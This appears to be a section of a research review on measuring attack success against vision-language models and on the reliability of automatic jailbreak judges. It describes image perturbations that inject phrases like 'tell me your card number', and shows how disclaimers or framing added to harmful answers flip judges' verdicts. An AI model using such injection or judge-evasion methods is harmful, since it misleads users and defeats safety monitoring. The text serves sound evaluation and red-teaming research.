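A judge that compares meanings would get both of these right. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) uses a language model as such a judge for untargeted attacks, checking whether the description of the attacked image differs in meaning from the description of the original. But an answer can change its meaning without becoming worse. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports that, in one test, rewording the question changed 8–23% of the answers of four VLMs for pathology slides, with no detectable change in accuracy. Roughly as many answers must have gone from wrong to right as from right to wrong, and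 others may have gone from one wrong answer to another. Counting every changed answer as a failure would have suggested a loss of accuracy that the test did not detect.

Partial matches make the criteria at the top of the ladder hard to apply. Two careful readers could disagree about whether "A white van with flashing lights" contains the concept of an ambulance. A search for the exact string "ambulance" can credit an attack with its hardest goal even when the model has correctly answered "There is no ambulance in this image." The ladder is therefore only roughly cumulative, because an answer can meet the strictest criterion without meeting the weaker ones.

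### Five success rates for one attack

Liu and Lao wanted to measure separately whether an attack disturbs the answer and whether it delivers the attacker's message. In their scenario, a user uploads a picture and asks a harmless question, and the attacker wants a chosen phrase to appear in the answer. They used seven phrases, including "visit www.example.com", "tell me your card number" and a claim that an election was rigged. They added each attack to seven pictures, within a budget of 16/255, and asked 15 questions about each result. Four small open VLMs answered the questions, which gave 6,615 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair for the clean picture and one for its altered version.

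DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a language model, judged every pair twice over. It rated the change in the answer as none, slight, substantial or complete, and the target content as none, weak, partial or confirmed. The results for all pairs are:

| Criterion | Pairs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text similarity below 0.85 | about 4,390 | 66.4% |
| Substantial or complete change, according to the judge | about 3,085 | 46.6% |
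| Any target-related content | 50 | 0.756% |
| Partial or confirmed target content | 19 | 0.287% |
| Exact or nearly exact target phrase | 2 | 0.030% |

Liu and Lao compared each answer with the model's clean answer rather than with the picture, so readers can't get an error rate from this table.

Most of the 50 answers with target-related content would be of little use to an attacker. In 31, the judge found only a fragment of the theme, such as the word "PRESIDENT" when the target was the claim about the election. Another 17 contained a variant. One model, attacked with the phrase "tell me your card number", described a shipping bill as a payment receipt with an account number and a bank name. The description is wrong, but it contains no request to the user. Even the confirmed answer that Liu and Lao print contains "http://www.example.com" without the word "visit", so a search for the complete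 phrase would have missed it. The looser rule is sensible here because the address is the part an attacker needs.

Some of the fragments may also be coincidences. An altered picture can look like a collage of text, and the description "advertisements and posters" counts as a weak match if the target happens to be an advertisement. Scoring each answer against a phrase from a different attack would show how often this happens, just as shuffled captions provide a baseline for CLIP scores. Liu and Lao don't report such a test.

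### What the VisInject rates depend on

The overall rate of 66.4% doesn't describe any of the four models:

| Model | Pairs | Text similarity below 0.85 | Substantial or complete change | Any target content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 2,205 | 100.0% | 79.2% | 0.907% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 735 | 100.0% | 56.2% | 0.952% |
| DeepSeek-VL-1.3B | 1,470 | 98.6% | 63.0% | 1.565% |
| BLIP-2 | 2,205 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.000% |

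BLIP-2 accounts for a third of the pairs, and its answers never changed. Among the other pairs, the text-similarity rule marks 99.5% as disturbed, the judge marks 70.0%, and 1.1% contain target-related content. The 66.4% average therefore depends almost entirely on how many pairs came from each model.

The same arithmetic explains another finding. Liu and Lao built attacks against sets of two, three and four models and tested each attack on the models in its set. Disturbance rose with the size of the set, from 50.0% to 66.2% to 74.7%. BLIP-2 was in every set. If its answers never change and the other models' answers nearly always do, the expected rates are about one half, two thirds and three quarters, whatever the added models contribute to the attack.

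Liu and Lao call BLIP-2 fully immune and suggest that its design, which compresses the image into 32 internal tokens before the language model receives it, may provide robustness without special training. Their appendix contains a simpler explanation, which is that BLIP-2 repeats the question as its answer for clean and altered pictures alike. The size of their file of stored verdicts suggests that it did this nearly every time. The file keeps one entry for each distinct combination of target, question and answers. If BLIP-2 always repeated the question, its 2,205 pairs would reduce to 7 × 15 = 105 entries, and adding the other models' 4,410 pairs would give at most 4,515. The file has 4,475. When a model repeats the question regardless of the picture, its answers can't show whether the perturbation affected what it sees, so these pairs are better treated as missing data than as evidence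 of robustness.

The claimed gap of about 90 times between disturbance and delivery is correct for one pair of rates, since 66.4% divided by 0.756% is 88. In one passage, Liu and Lao apply the claim to the judge's rate of 46.6%, which gives a ratio of 62. Removing BLIP-2 changes neither ratio, because it contributes only zeros to the rates being compared.

A more serious problem is the baseline for disturbance. The models always chose the most probable next word-piece, so asking again about the same clean picture should return the same answer, and no repeats were reported. Liu and Lao needed to compare the attack with a harmless change to the picture, such as random noise as large as the attack's. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, give some idea of how often harmless changes alter answers. They also switched sampling off, and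 they made 27 edits to each image, including shifts of a few pixels, narrow borders, slight rescaling, rotations by 30 degrees and overlaid text. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, one of the models in VisInject, changed its answer after 9% of the edits. On 52% of the image–question pairs, at least one edit changed the answer. For sideways shifts alone, which are invisible or nearly so, the figures were 8% and 24%.

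Those were short answers such as "yes" or "B". VisInject's answers run to about 150 tokens, and a single changed word alters the text from which the model continues. Harmless noise might therefore push many of these descriptions below a similarity of 0.85, and the 100% for both Qwen models could include a lot of ordinary rewording. The judge's figures are less affected because the judge is instructed to ignore minor changes of wording. I still expect the attack to have a real effect at 16/255, but the size of that effect is unknown without the control.

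The delivery rates are also limited, because VisInject joins two published attacks and the rates don't show how well either works alone. The first attack optimises a synthetic image that makes several VLMs produce the phrase. The second, AnyAttack, uses a pretrained network to convert that image into faint noise for an ordinary picture. Liu and Lao acknowledge that AnyAttack has no mechanism for carrying a specific phrase, and that words often fail to survive the conversion. In one answer, the address "support@fakecorp.com" had become "info@xyzlogistics.com". The 0.030% isn't a limit on what altered images can do either, since the direct attacks on ordinary LLaVA by Malik and colleagues nearly always succeeded.

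For the same reason, VisInject doesn't show that the published success rates of 60–80% for attacks of this type are inflated. Many of those rates count harmful compliance, as Liu and Lao note, and compliance is different from both disturbance and delivery of a phrase.

Errors by the judge, DeepSeek, are unlikely to account for the gap. Liu and Lao calibrated it against a labeller they call "human", which was in fact Claude Opus 4.7, another language model, so the agreement figures don't measure agreement with people. In that comparison, DeepSeek missed two of three partial cases and two of six weak ones. Even if it had missed two thirds of all target-related answers, the true number would be 150 instead of 50, or only 2.3% of pairs.

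Liu and Lao also report that delivery is concentrated on screenshots and documents. In their data, however, target-related content of any kind appeared at nearly the same rate for the four screenshots and scans (29 of 3,780 pairs, or 0.77%) as for the three photographs (21 of 2,835, or 0.74%). The bill and the code screenshot had the highest rates, but the chat screenshot had no such cases. The pattern may be real for the confirmed and partial cases, but there are only 19 of them.

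### Half a point for a fooled model

*Chain of Attack* (Xie, Bie and colleagues, 2024) distinguished between fooling a model and controlling it before VisInject did. It tested a transfer attack at 8/255 on five open models. A language model compared each answer with a description of the original image and with the target text. It gave 1 point if the answer resembled the target, half a point if it resembled neither text, and 0 if it still resembled the original description.

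Xie and colleagues report two rates. "Fool" is the share of answers that no longer resemble the original description, whether or not they resemble the target. "Target" looks like the share that resemble the target, but by their formula it is the average number of points. Let h be the share of full hits and f the share of answers that are only fooled. Then

Target = h + f/2 and Fool = h + f

so h = 2 × Target − Fool. Applying this to the published rates for their attack gives the last two columns:

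| Model | "Target" | "Fool" | Full hits | Only fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViECap | 98.4% | 99.5% | 97.3% | 2.2% |
| UniDiffuser | 94.2% | 98.9% | 89.5% | 9.4% |
| SmallCap | 56.8% | 66.5% | 47.1% | 19.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 14.5% | 28.4% | 0.6% | 27.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | 12.3% | 24.3% | 0.3% | 24.0% |

The choice of criterion makes little difference for ViECap and UniDiffuser, because nearly every fooled answer also resembled the target. For LLaVA, however, reading 14.5% as the targeted success rate would suggest that the attacker controls about one answer in seven, when the formula implies about one in 170.

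The published numbers fit this reading. Xie and colleagues tested five attacks on each model, and "Target" is at least half of "Fool" in all 25 combinations, as the formula requires. In the ten that involve LLaVA, "Target" is between 50% and 60% of "Fool". If "Target" were a separate count of full hits, there would be no reason to expect it to stay so close to half.

The half-points also exaggerate how much attacks have improved at controlling what the model describes. The best earlier attack on the smaller LLaVA, a version of the 2023 method by Zhao and colleagues, had a "Target" rate of 3.0%, so Chain of Attack seems almost five times as effective. But the share of full hits rose only from 0.4% to 0.6%, a difference that rounding could produce, while the share of answers that were only fooled rose from 5.2% to 27.8%. Chain of Attack is much better at making LLaVA describe something else,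 but there is no good evidence that it is better at controlling what LLaVA describes instead.

The "fooled" rate may also be above zero without an attack. Another model wrote the description of the original image, so an unattacked model that describes the picture differently could count as fooled. Xie and colleagues leave these two rates blank for clean images. The weakest attack fooled the smaller LLaVA on only 3.0% of images, so its baseline is probably low and most of the 28.4% is probably due to the attack. The weakest attack fooled ViECap on 17.4% of images, but part of that may be ordinary disagreement between two captioning models.

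### "Not refused" and "complied"

In studies of harmful requests, the loose criterion is the absence of a refusal. Ren, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Seeing the Threat*, point out that many studies search for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I can't help with that" and calculate the attack success rate as 1 minus the refusal rate. An irrelevant answer, such as a description of the wallpaper, then counts as a successful attack. They propose dividing answers into refusals, failures to follow the instruction, and harmful compliance, with shares that add up to 100%.

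They tested four open VLMs on four collections of harmful requests. Only one collection uses adversarial images in the sense of small pixel changes. The others write the request into a picture, or divide its meaning between picture and text. GPT-4o-mini classified each answer three times, and the majority decided. It also divided refusals into hard ones, which give nothing, soft ones, which offer only general background, and partial ones, which fulfil some of the request. From the published shares one can calculate the success rate under four rules:

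| Model | No hard refusal | No refusal of any kind | Full or partial compliance | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 88% | 80% | 10% | 4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 87% | 63% | 67% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 77% | 60% | 73% | 59% |
| InternVL 2.5 | 68% | 58% | 65% | 57% |

Llama is the least safe of the four models under the first two rules and by far the safest under the others. It complied with 4% of the requests and failed to follow the instruction in 76%. For Qwen and InternVL, which nearly always engaged with the request, the "no refusal" and "full compliance" rates differ by only one percentage point. The "no refusal" rule is therefore most misleading for models that often misunderstand their input.

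The difference also appears in the collection with altered pixels. Llama didn't refuse 42% of those requests and LLaVA didn't refuse 25%, but Llama complied with 9% and LLaVA with 19%.

However, a search for refusal phrases would probably have given Llama a rate below 80%. Llama often declined requests because it treated them as questions about someone's identity. GPT-4o-mini was instructed to choose failure to follow the instruction over refusal when both applied, so it may have put many answers that begin with "I cannot" in the first category. A string search would have counted some of these as refusals, but Ren and colleagues didn't run one on the same answers.

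*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* compares a keyword rule with scoring by content on text-only models. For attacks that translate the request into a language with little training data, the keyword rule gave success rates of 92% to 100% on three models, while a judge that rated the content gave 0% to 6%. The paper does not fully specify how the responses were selected, so the criterion may not explain the whole difference.

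"Full compliance" also needs checking, because some requests in these collections aren't harmful. One asks for a remedy for high blood pressure. LLaVA recommended lifestyle changes, but the collection expects a refusal. When Ren and colleagues removed requests for medical, legal and financial advice, the success rates fell. They also rated how useful each harmful answer was, from 0 to 1, but the overall score they report for InternVL is 1.43, so I would disregard the overall scores.

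A separate question is whether a failure to follow the instruction counts as safe. In *MSTS*, Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) had people label the answers of ten VLMs to 400 unsafe prompts, without any adversarial attack. They call an answer safe by design if the model recognised the danger, and safe by accident if it misunderstood the prompt, asked for clarification or wrote nonsense. For example, one model, xGen-MM, asked for more details when the user wrote "I am going to eat this" with a picture of dishwasher tablets. Its answers were unsafe for 14.0% of the prompts and safe by accident for 54.0%.

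Two other models, Qwen2-VL and MiniCPM 2.6, both gave unsafe answers to 7.3% of prompts, but Qwen2-VL was safe by accident on 53.0% and MiniCPM on 9.0%. Excluding the accidentally safe answers, the unsafe rate was about 16% for Qwen2-VL and about 8% for MiniCPM. This adjustment assumes that a model would handle the prompts it misunderstood like those it understood, which nobody has tested. But equal unsafe rates clearly don't mean two models are equally good at recognising danger. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that also take audio, describes the same distortion and recommends checking comprehension before scoring safety.

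### Matching the criterion to the question

When measuring reliability, any wrong or useless answer counts as a failure, whether or not an attacker chose the error. An untargeted criterion is suitable if it compares answers with the picture. The error rates on clean images and on harmlessly edited ones should be reported with the error rate under attack, since a model that changes its answer after a shift of a few pixels is unreliable even without an attacker.

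A targeted criterion suits questions about what an attacker can control. How strict it should be depends on the message. Only an exact match should count for a web address, because an address with one wrong letter is useless. A false claim about an election is harmful in any wording, so paraphrases should count. A targeted criterion should not give half a point when the model is fooled into some other wrong answer, because an attacker who needs a particular address gains nothing from an unrelated description.

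The success rate depends as much on what is counted as on how strict the criterion is. VisInject's two confirmed answers are 0.030% of all pairs, which estimates the chance of success for a random combination of phrase, picture, question and model. But an attacker who has a copy of the model can try many pictures in private and use only one that works. Liu and Lao made 21 altered pictures for the web address. Two of them, or nearly 10%, made Qwen2.5-VL-3B output the address in answer to at least one question, though both appear to be versions of the same code screenshot. Because the model doesn't sample, the same picture and question should succeed again.

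Measuring misuse calls for a compliance criterion that examines the content of the answer, because an answer can change or lack a refusal without giving the user anything dangerous. Failures to follow the instruction should be counted separately, because their meaning depends on the claim being tested. They are harmless outputs for a claim about what this model produces today, but weak evidence about a successor that understands its input better. Röttger and colleagues warn that such a model might well give unsafe answers to the same requests.

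All of these criteria can be applied after the experiment if the researchers publish the answers as well as the rates. Liu and Lao have released all 6,615 pairs and the judge's verdicts, so anyone could score the answers against the wrong target phrases, or have people label a sample for errors, without attacking a model again.

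## Checks of automatic judges against human labels and against each other

Most studies use an automatic judge to score answers. Several teams have compared such judges with human labels, and their results range from almost complete agreement to agreement little better than chance. The results differ partly because the teams had people label very different samples of answers.

### Four kinds of judge

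*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers that test language models for harmful output. To judge the outputs, 39 papers used trained classifiers, 35 used language models with grading instructions, 14 searched for refusal phrases and 13 used human labels, with some using more than one method. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none, so what counts as harm often depends on the judge.

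| Judge | How it decides | Typical false positive | Typical false negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal search | counts every answer without a stock refusal phrase | an obvious joke in reply to a request for fake news | an apology followed by the dangerous instructions |
| Trained classifier | compares the answer with harm categories learned from labelled examples | a refusal that mentions a bomb | fake news, if no category covers misinformation |
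| Prompted language model | follows written grading instructions | an alarming answer with nothing usable in it | harmful content after a disclaimer |
| Person | reads the answer and applies a guideline | code that looks malicious but wouldn't run, if the guideline requires working code | a technical answer whose danger the reader doesn't recognise |

Studies of transfer attacks use judges from the same families. A prompted language model produces GPTScore, and keyword matching is a string search if a program does the matching.

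An automatic judge can suit one attack but not another. Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks*, tested a robust vision encoder against three kinds of jailbreak. The first makes the model likely to open its answer with a phrase such as "Sure". A search for refusal phrases judges this attack poorly, because an answer can begin this way and contain nothing harmful. The second uses an image optimised on 66 derogatory sentences. A classifier trained on insults would recognise similar output but could miss politely worded instructions for a crime. The third moves the harmful request from the text into the picture. If the model misreads the picture and only describes it, a refusal search counts the description as a successful attack.

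### Eight judges on the same answers

Wan and colleagues also had eight automatic judges score the same answers. The answers came from two open text-only models, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion), which were given the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a public collection. One of the attacks, GCG, adds an optimised string to the request. The first author labelled all 1,040 answers to this attack and found 48 real successes. The last two columns below are calculated from the published error counts for four of the judges.

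| Judge | Successes missed (of 48) | Failures marked as successes (of 992) | Judge precision | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | | | | 4.6% |
| Refusal search | 7 | 27 | 60% | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 69% | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 82% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 22% | 5.6% |

Of these four judges, OpenAI Moderation, a general content filter, comes closest to the human success rate, but only because its false positives roughly offset the successes it missed. It found just 13 of 48. It judged 92% of the answers correctly, while a judge that labelled every answer a failed attack would have been right 95% of the time. When successes are rare, neither a plausible overall rate nor high accuracy is good evidence that a judge works.

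Two of the judges ranked the two models in opposite orders. The HarmBench classifier gave attack success rates of 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, while OpenAI Moderation gave 3.5% and 7.7%. The human labels gave 4.2% and 5.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 real successes on Llama 3, and 14 of those were answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation wrongly marked 34 of Llama 3's answers as successes, and the refusal search identified 32 of them as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. After Wan and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, only the difference between the models under OpenAI Moderation remained statistically significant.

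The success rate also depended on the cut-off. One prompted judge rated harm from 1 to 5. Counting ratings of 3 and above gave a success rate of 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%. For a judge with a scale from 0 to 10, the rate varied only between 5.6% and 6.2% as the cut-off moved, because most of its ratings were at one end of the scale or the other.

Very large differences between attacks remained despite all of this. The second attack altered the models internally so that they stopped refusing, and all eight judges scored it 58 to 91 percentage points above GCG.

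One person produced the human labels and wrote the guideline for them after a pilot round, so the labels are more a reference point than a ground truth. For weapons and hacking, the guideline counts a response as compliant even if its steps wouldn't work, but fake news counts only if it is plausible enough to do harm. A judge that uses a different definition will disagree with these labels even if it reads the responses correctly. GPT-4o with explicit written criteria matched the labels most closely, with a Cohen's κ of 0.81 (κ measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement).

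### An audit of answers already flagged as harmful

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports much worse results from a larger set of labels. Its researchers took 100 requests from HarmBench, another public test set, and attacked four open models with text alone: Gemma 3 with 1 billion and 27 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and Qwen 3 with 32 billion. They used GCG and four other methods:

- Direct prompting sends the unaltered request repeatedly.
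- GCG-REINFORCE is a version of GCG that uses a judge's scores during the optimisation.
- PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request.
- Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 slightly varied attempts at a request and selects the answer that a judge finds most likely to be harmful.

People rated 6,642 answers from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Ratings of 3 or more counted as harmful, which included partial compliance with many caveats and instructions that would fail in practice. The researchers rated 2,370 answers themselves and paid annotators to rate the rest. When they reviewed 90 of the annotators' assignments, they agreed with 95% of the verdicts on whether an answer was harmful.

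They then compared the labels with the verdicts of four judges (Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3) on 2,746 answers. Half of the answers were harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Accuracy depended on the model under attack. With direct prompting, the HarmBench classifier judged about 45% of Llama's answers correctly and 58% of the larger Gemma's.

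A badly placed cut-off can't explain this, because JailJudge also did poorly on AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off. AUROC is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen harmful answer a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, and 0.5 is chance. On Llama's answers, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE, the attack that had optimised against a judge's scores, to 0.64 for GCG. GCG-REINFORCE would be expected to be the hardest to assess if its optimisation had found answers that look harmful to judges in general, but one judge on one model isn't much evidence for that.

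Labelling mistakes can't explain it either. If 5% of all labels were wrong, a perfect judge would still have agreed with the labels on about 90% of the balanced sample.

The paper lists 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The percentages are probably swapped, because the paper also states that ratings became less common from 1 to 5. In that case, only about one labelled answer in five was harmful, which affects how one reads the result.

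That proportion is striking because StrongREJECT, an automatic judge that scores harmfulness from 0 to 1, had already scored every one of these answers above 0.5. The researchers had people label only answers above that threshold because most attempts end in a plain refusal, and labelling thousands of refusals would have used up the budget. The accuracy figures therefore apply only to answers that passed this filter.

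Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are plain refusals and 100 are hard to classify. Half of the hard ones are successful attacks. A judge recognises every refusal but classifies only 60 of the hard answers correctly. Its accuracy is 96% on the full set, but an audit will measure 60% if a filter removes the refusals first.

The experiment by Wan and colleagues shows the same pattern in real data. All eight judges rejected 918 of the 1,040 answers and accepted 10. The published error counts imply that the human label contradicted at most seven of these 928 unanimous verdicts. Nearly all the errors were among the 112 answers on which the judges disagreed. The refusal search matched the human label on 97% of all the answers, but on only 71% to 76% of those 112.

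A smaller check without such a filter supports this explanation. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) uses Llama Guard 3, one of the four judges in the audit, to score attacks on text models. Two people rated answers from across the paper's experimental conditions. On the 97 answers with a stored verdict, Llama Guard 3 agreed with the human consensus 94.8% of the time. All five errors were harmless answers it had marked as successful attacks.

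"Near chance" describes how well these judges recheck answers that StrongREJECT has flagged, not their accuracy on everything a model writes. The audit is still worrying for anyone who uses automatic judges to evaluate strong attacks, because an attack that generates thousands of attempts and keeps the most promising one produces this kind of filtered sample.

The filter also excludes successful attacks that StrongREJECT misses, so nobody labels them and the audit can lower an attack's success rate but not raise it. Human ratings of harm did not rise as the attacks continued to optimise, but this finding needs the same caution. The researchers acknowledge that the filter probably removed the early refusals, which would make the starting point look more harmful than it was.

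### Precision correction in practice

In its main example, *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies each attack's success rate by judge precision, the share of flagged answers that really are harmful. Best-of-N has the highest success rate before this adjustment and the lowest after it, because it gives the judge many more chances to flag a harmless answer.

However, last place may be too harsh. The original rate counts requests with at least one flagged answer, while precision applies to single answers. Multiplying the two is right if each successful request has exactly one flagged answer. If a request has n flagged answers and each flag is independently correct with probability p, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At a precision of 20%, this chance is 20% for one flagged answer, 67% for five and 89% for ten.

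The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) applies this version of the correction to its own attack and finds that the success rate falls but still improves on that of an earlier method.

This version can overstate the true success rate, because false positives tend to cluster on certain requests. A precision of 20% could mean that the flagged answers are all real successes for one request in five and all false positives for the rest. The true success rate would then stay at 20% however many flagged answers researchers collected. In the audit, judges were much less accurate on some requests than on others, so some clustering is likely, and the true rate for Best-of-N probably lies between the results of the two calculations.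 Reading several flagged answers for each request would remove the need to assume how much false positives cluster.

Correcting for precision also doesn't account for successful attacks that the judge missed. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with human labels on 596 text answers from the validation set of the HarmBench classifier. Three people had labelled each answer, and Gao used the majority verdict. One judge was the HarmBench classifier itself, and the others were small open language models given a short grading prompt. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

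| Judge | Judge precision | True positive rate | Measured success rate | After multiplying by precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | | | 45% | |
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | 53% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 17% | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 6% | 3% | 3% |

The measured success rate for the same answers ranges from 3% to 53%, depending on the judge. Correction brings the HarmBench classifier's rate within about one percentage point of the human rate, because the classifier misses almost no successful attacks. The same correction moves Phi-3.5-mini's rate further from the human rate and barely changes the rates from the two Qwen models, whose few positive verdicts are mostly right.

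The fuller correction uses both the true and the false positive rate and can in principle add back successes that the judge missed. For Qwen2.5-3B, however, it would multiply any error in the measured success rate by about 19.

The low true positive rates may not be typical of prompted judges. Gao used models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, stored their weights at reduced precision, and gave them a single untuned prompt. He acknowledges that the prompt's wording may explain part of the result. GPT-4o with explicit criteria did far better in the comparison by Wan and colleagues.

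The HarmBench classifier, however, had an advantage because it was tested on its own validation set. Its precision was almost the same in the AdvBench experiment (82%), but its true positive rate there was only 56%. Gao recommends dedicated classifiers over prompted judges, but that advice would have worked poorly in an experiment with many requests for misinformation. A judge's error rates depend on the combination of model, attack and requests, so researchers need to measure them on a sample of their own answers.

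When successes are rare, estimating how many a judge missed requires people to label many of the answers it rejected. In the AdvBench experiment, the HarmBench classifier rejected 1,007 answers, of which 21 were real successes. A random sample of 100 rejected answers would contain about two of them, far too few for a useful estimate.

### Verdicts that depend on tone and framing

Gao also tested whether judges respond to the harmful content or to the wording around it. He took answers that each judge had correctly marked as harmful and added harmless text, leaving the harmful part unchanged. At least one of four additions reversed the verdict in 57% to 100% of cases for the three prompted judges, but in 3.4% for the HarmBench classifier. Adding a single refusal sentence at the start reversed 39% to 88% of the prompted judges' verdicts.

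Two people checked 80 of the reversed cases and, after resolving five disagreements, agreed that all 80 were still harmful. In two of the five, the refusal sentence had misled one of the people as well. An attack with full access to the HarmBench classifier's weights also reversed 21 of 30 confident verdicts from that classifier.

*Style Over Substance* (2026) reports much smaller effects. It covers eight judges and 600 replies, half of them harmful and half refusals. Additions that changed only the tone reversed 2.1% of correct verdicts for GPT-4o-mini, 1.7% for Llama Guard 4 and at most 0.6% for the other judges that are language models. Additions that made a claim had larger effects. Presenting a harmful reply as educational reversed 12.3% of one judge's correct verdicts, though no more than 3.5% for any of the other seven.

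The two studies used different judges and different added texts, so the gap between their results doesn't show which matters more. Gao's highest figure, 100%, is also based on only 16 answers. But both studies give a reason to expect a judge's error rate to vary between models. If a model tends to open with a disclaimer and then comply, a judge that gives too much weight to the disclaimer will rate the model as safer than it is.

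### Replacing one judge with another

Checking an automatic judge against human labels takes people many hours of reading. Having a second automatic judge score the same answers is faster, and two teams have done this for VLMs.

Cui, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker*, measured how often GPT-4o complied with harmful requests that combined pictures and text. Because GPT-4o was also the judge and might grade its own answers unusually, they had ByteDance's Seed 2.0 score the same 1,680 answers with the same instructions. The attack success rate fell only from 82.02% to 81.13%, and the ranking of the main attacks stayed the same.

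This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on GPT-4o grading itself. But the two judges disagreed more often than the totals suggest. The rate changed by two or three percentage points in each of the 13 request categories, falling in eight and rising in five. At least 39 verdicts must have changed to produce those shifts, although the net change was only 15. More changes could have cancelled out within a category, but the number is unknown because Cui and colleagues don't report how often the judges agreed on individual answers.

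The other test, in *Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, 2026), produced a much larger change. The paper studied transfer attacks that try to make a VLM describe a target image, and scored them with GPTScore at a cut-off of 0.5. Its usual judge was Qwen3.8-27B. In an appendix, GPT-6.1 Terra rated the same pairs of captions from six open VLMs. The two judges' ratings had a linear correlation of 0.937 over 36,000 pairs, but the resulting success rates for the strongest existing attack differed by 10 to 15 percentage points. "Gain" in the table is the improvement from the paper's own method, SPARK, which gives the attack a better starting point.

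| Test images | Success rate, Qwen judge | Success rate, GPT judge | Gain, Qwen judge | Gain, GPT judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, classes SPARK was trained on | 72.6% | 82.4% | 3.7 points | 2.9 points |
| ImageNet, other classes | 69.5% | 80.2% | 4.8 points | 3.8 points |
| ObjectNet | 53.6% | 68.6% | 5.9 points | 4.4 points |

A correlation doesn't show whether one judge gives higher ratings than the other. GPT-6.1 Terra's ratings were on average 0.116 higher than the Qwen judge's. If every rating had been higher by exactly that amount, the correlation would have been 1, but each answer that the Qwen judge rated between 0.384 and 0.5 would have changed from a failure to a success. Cui and colleagues probably saw a smaller change because fewer of their answers were close to the cut-off.

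The main conclusion of Shahgir and colleagues holds under both judges, since SPARK improves the average success rate on every image set. However, the ranking of the tested models depends partly on the judge. On ObjectNet, the Qwen judge found Qwen3-VL slightly more vulnerable than Gemma 4 (64.4% against 62.9%), while the GPT judge found Gemma 4 clearly more vulnerable (81.0% against 76.1%). The judges also ranked these two models in opposite orders on the first set of ImageNet images. The appendix includes no human labels, so it doesn't show which judge is more accurate.

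### How two judges can agree and both be wrong

The agreement rate between two judges can be misleading, because judges that make the same errors agree more often but their shared verdicts are less trustworthy. Suppose two judges each label 80% of answers correctly. If their errors are independent, they will agree on 68% of the answers, and 94% of those shared verdicts will be correct. If they make exactly the same errors, they will agree on every answer, but only 80% of the shared verdicts will be correct.

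The judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* seem to share many of their errors. The researchers measured agreement with what they call the Judge Concordance score. If p is the fraction of judges that mark an answer as harmful, then

S = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Agreement among four judges scores 1 for a unanimous verdict, 0.19 for a three-to-one split and 0 for an even split. On several requests, the average agreement score was close to 1 even though the judges mostly contradicted the human labels. Averaging all the judges' ratings didn't make them match the human ratings either.

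A second test also suggests that the judges tend to make errors on the same answers. The researchers took the answers that three of the four judges had got wrong and measured the remaining judge's accuracy on them. If errors were independent, this accuracy should have been about the same as the judge's overall accuracy. For three of the judges, it fell from 51–59% overall to 17–30%. Part of this drop may come from incorrect human labels, because when a label is wrong, every judge that reads the answer correctly is counted as wrong.

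The researchers built JudgeStressTest, a test set for future judges, from 971 answers on which at most one of the four judges matched the human label. They also propose ReliableBench, which consists of the 41 requests on which the judges were most accurate and raises their average accuracy to 70%. Using it would reduce measurement error, but three verdicts in ten would still be wrong on a balanced sample. Leaving out the other 59 requests also changes what the benchmark measures. If judges are bad at recognising subtle propaganda, for example, a benchmark of easily judged requests will provide little evidence of whether a model produces it.

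Two judges can make the same errors because they learned from similar examples and respond to the same alarming words, or because they lack the same information. In the experiment by Shahgir and colleagues, the judges read two captions of at most 20 words each and never saw the pictures. If a VLM describes both the target picture of an ambulance and the altered photograph of a white van as "a vehicle on a road", any competent judge of the captions will record a successful attack, although the caption is true of the van.

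Showing the judge the picture would help with this case, but Wang, Pang and colleagues found that slightly altered images can also mislead judges that see the images (*On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, 2026).

All the human-labelled audits above used text-only requests, so their error rates may not carry over to answers about pictures. A VLM can also misread the picture, and a judge has to distinguish the resulting answers from refusals and from compliance. The two judge-swap tests use VLM answers, but they compare automatic judges only with each other. The "human" labels used in VisInject's calibration came from another language model.

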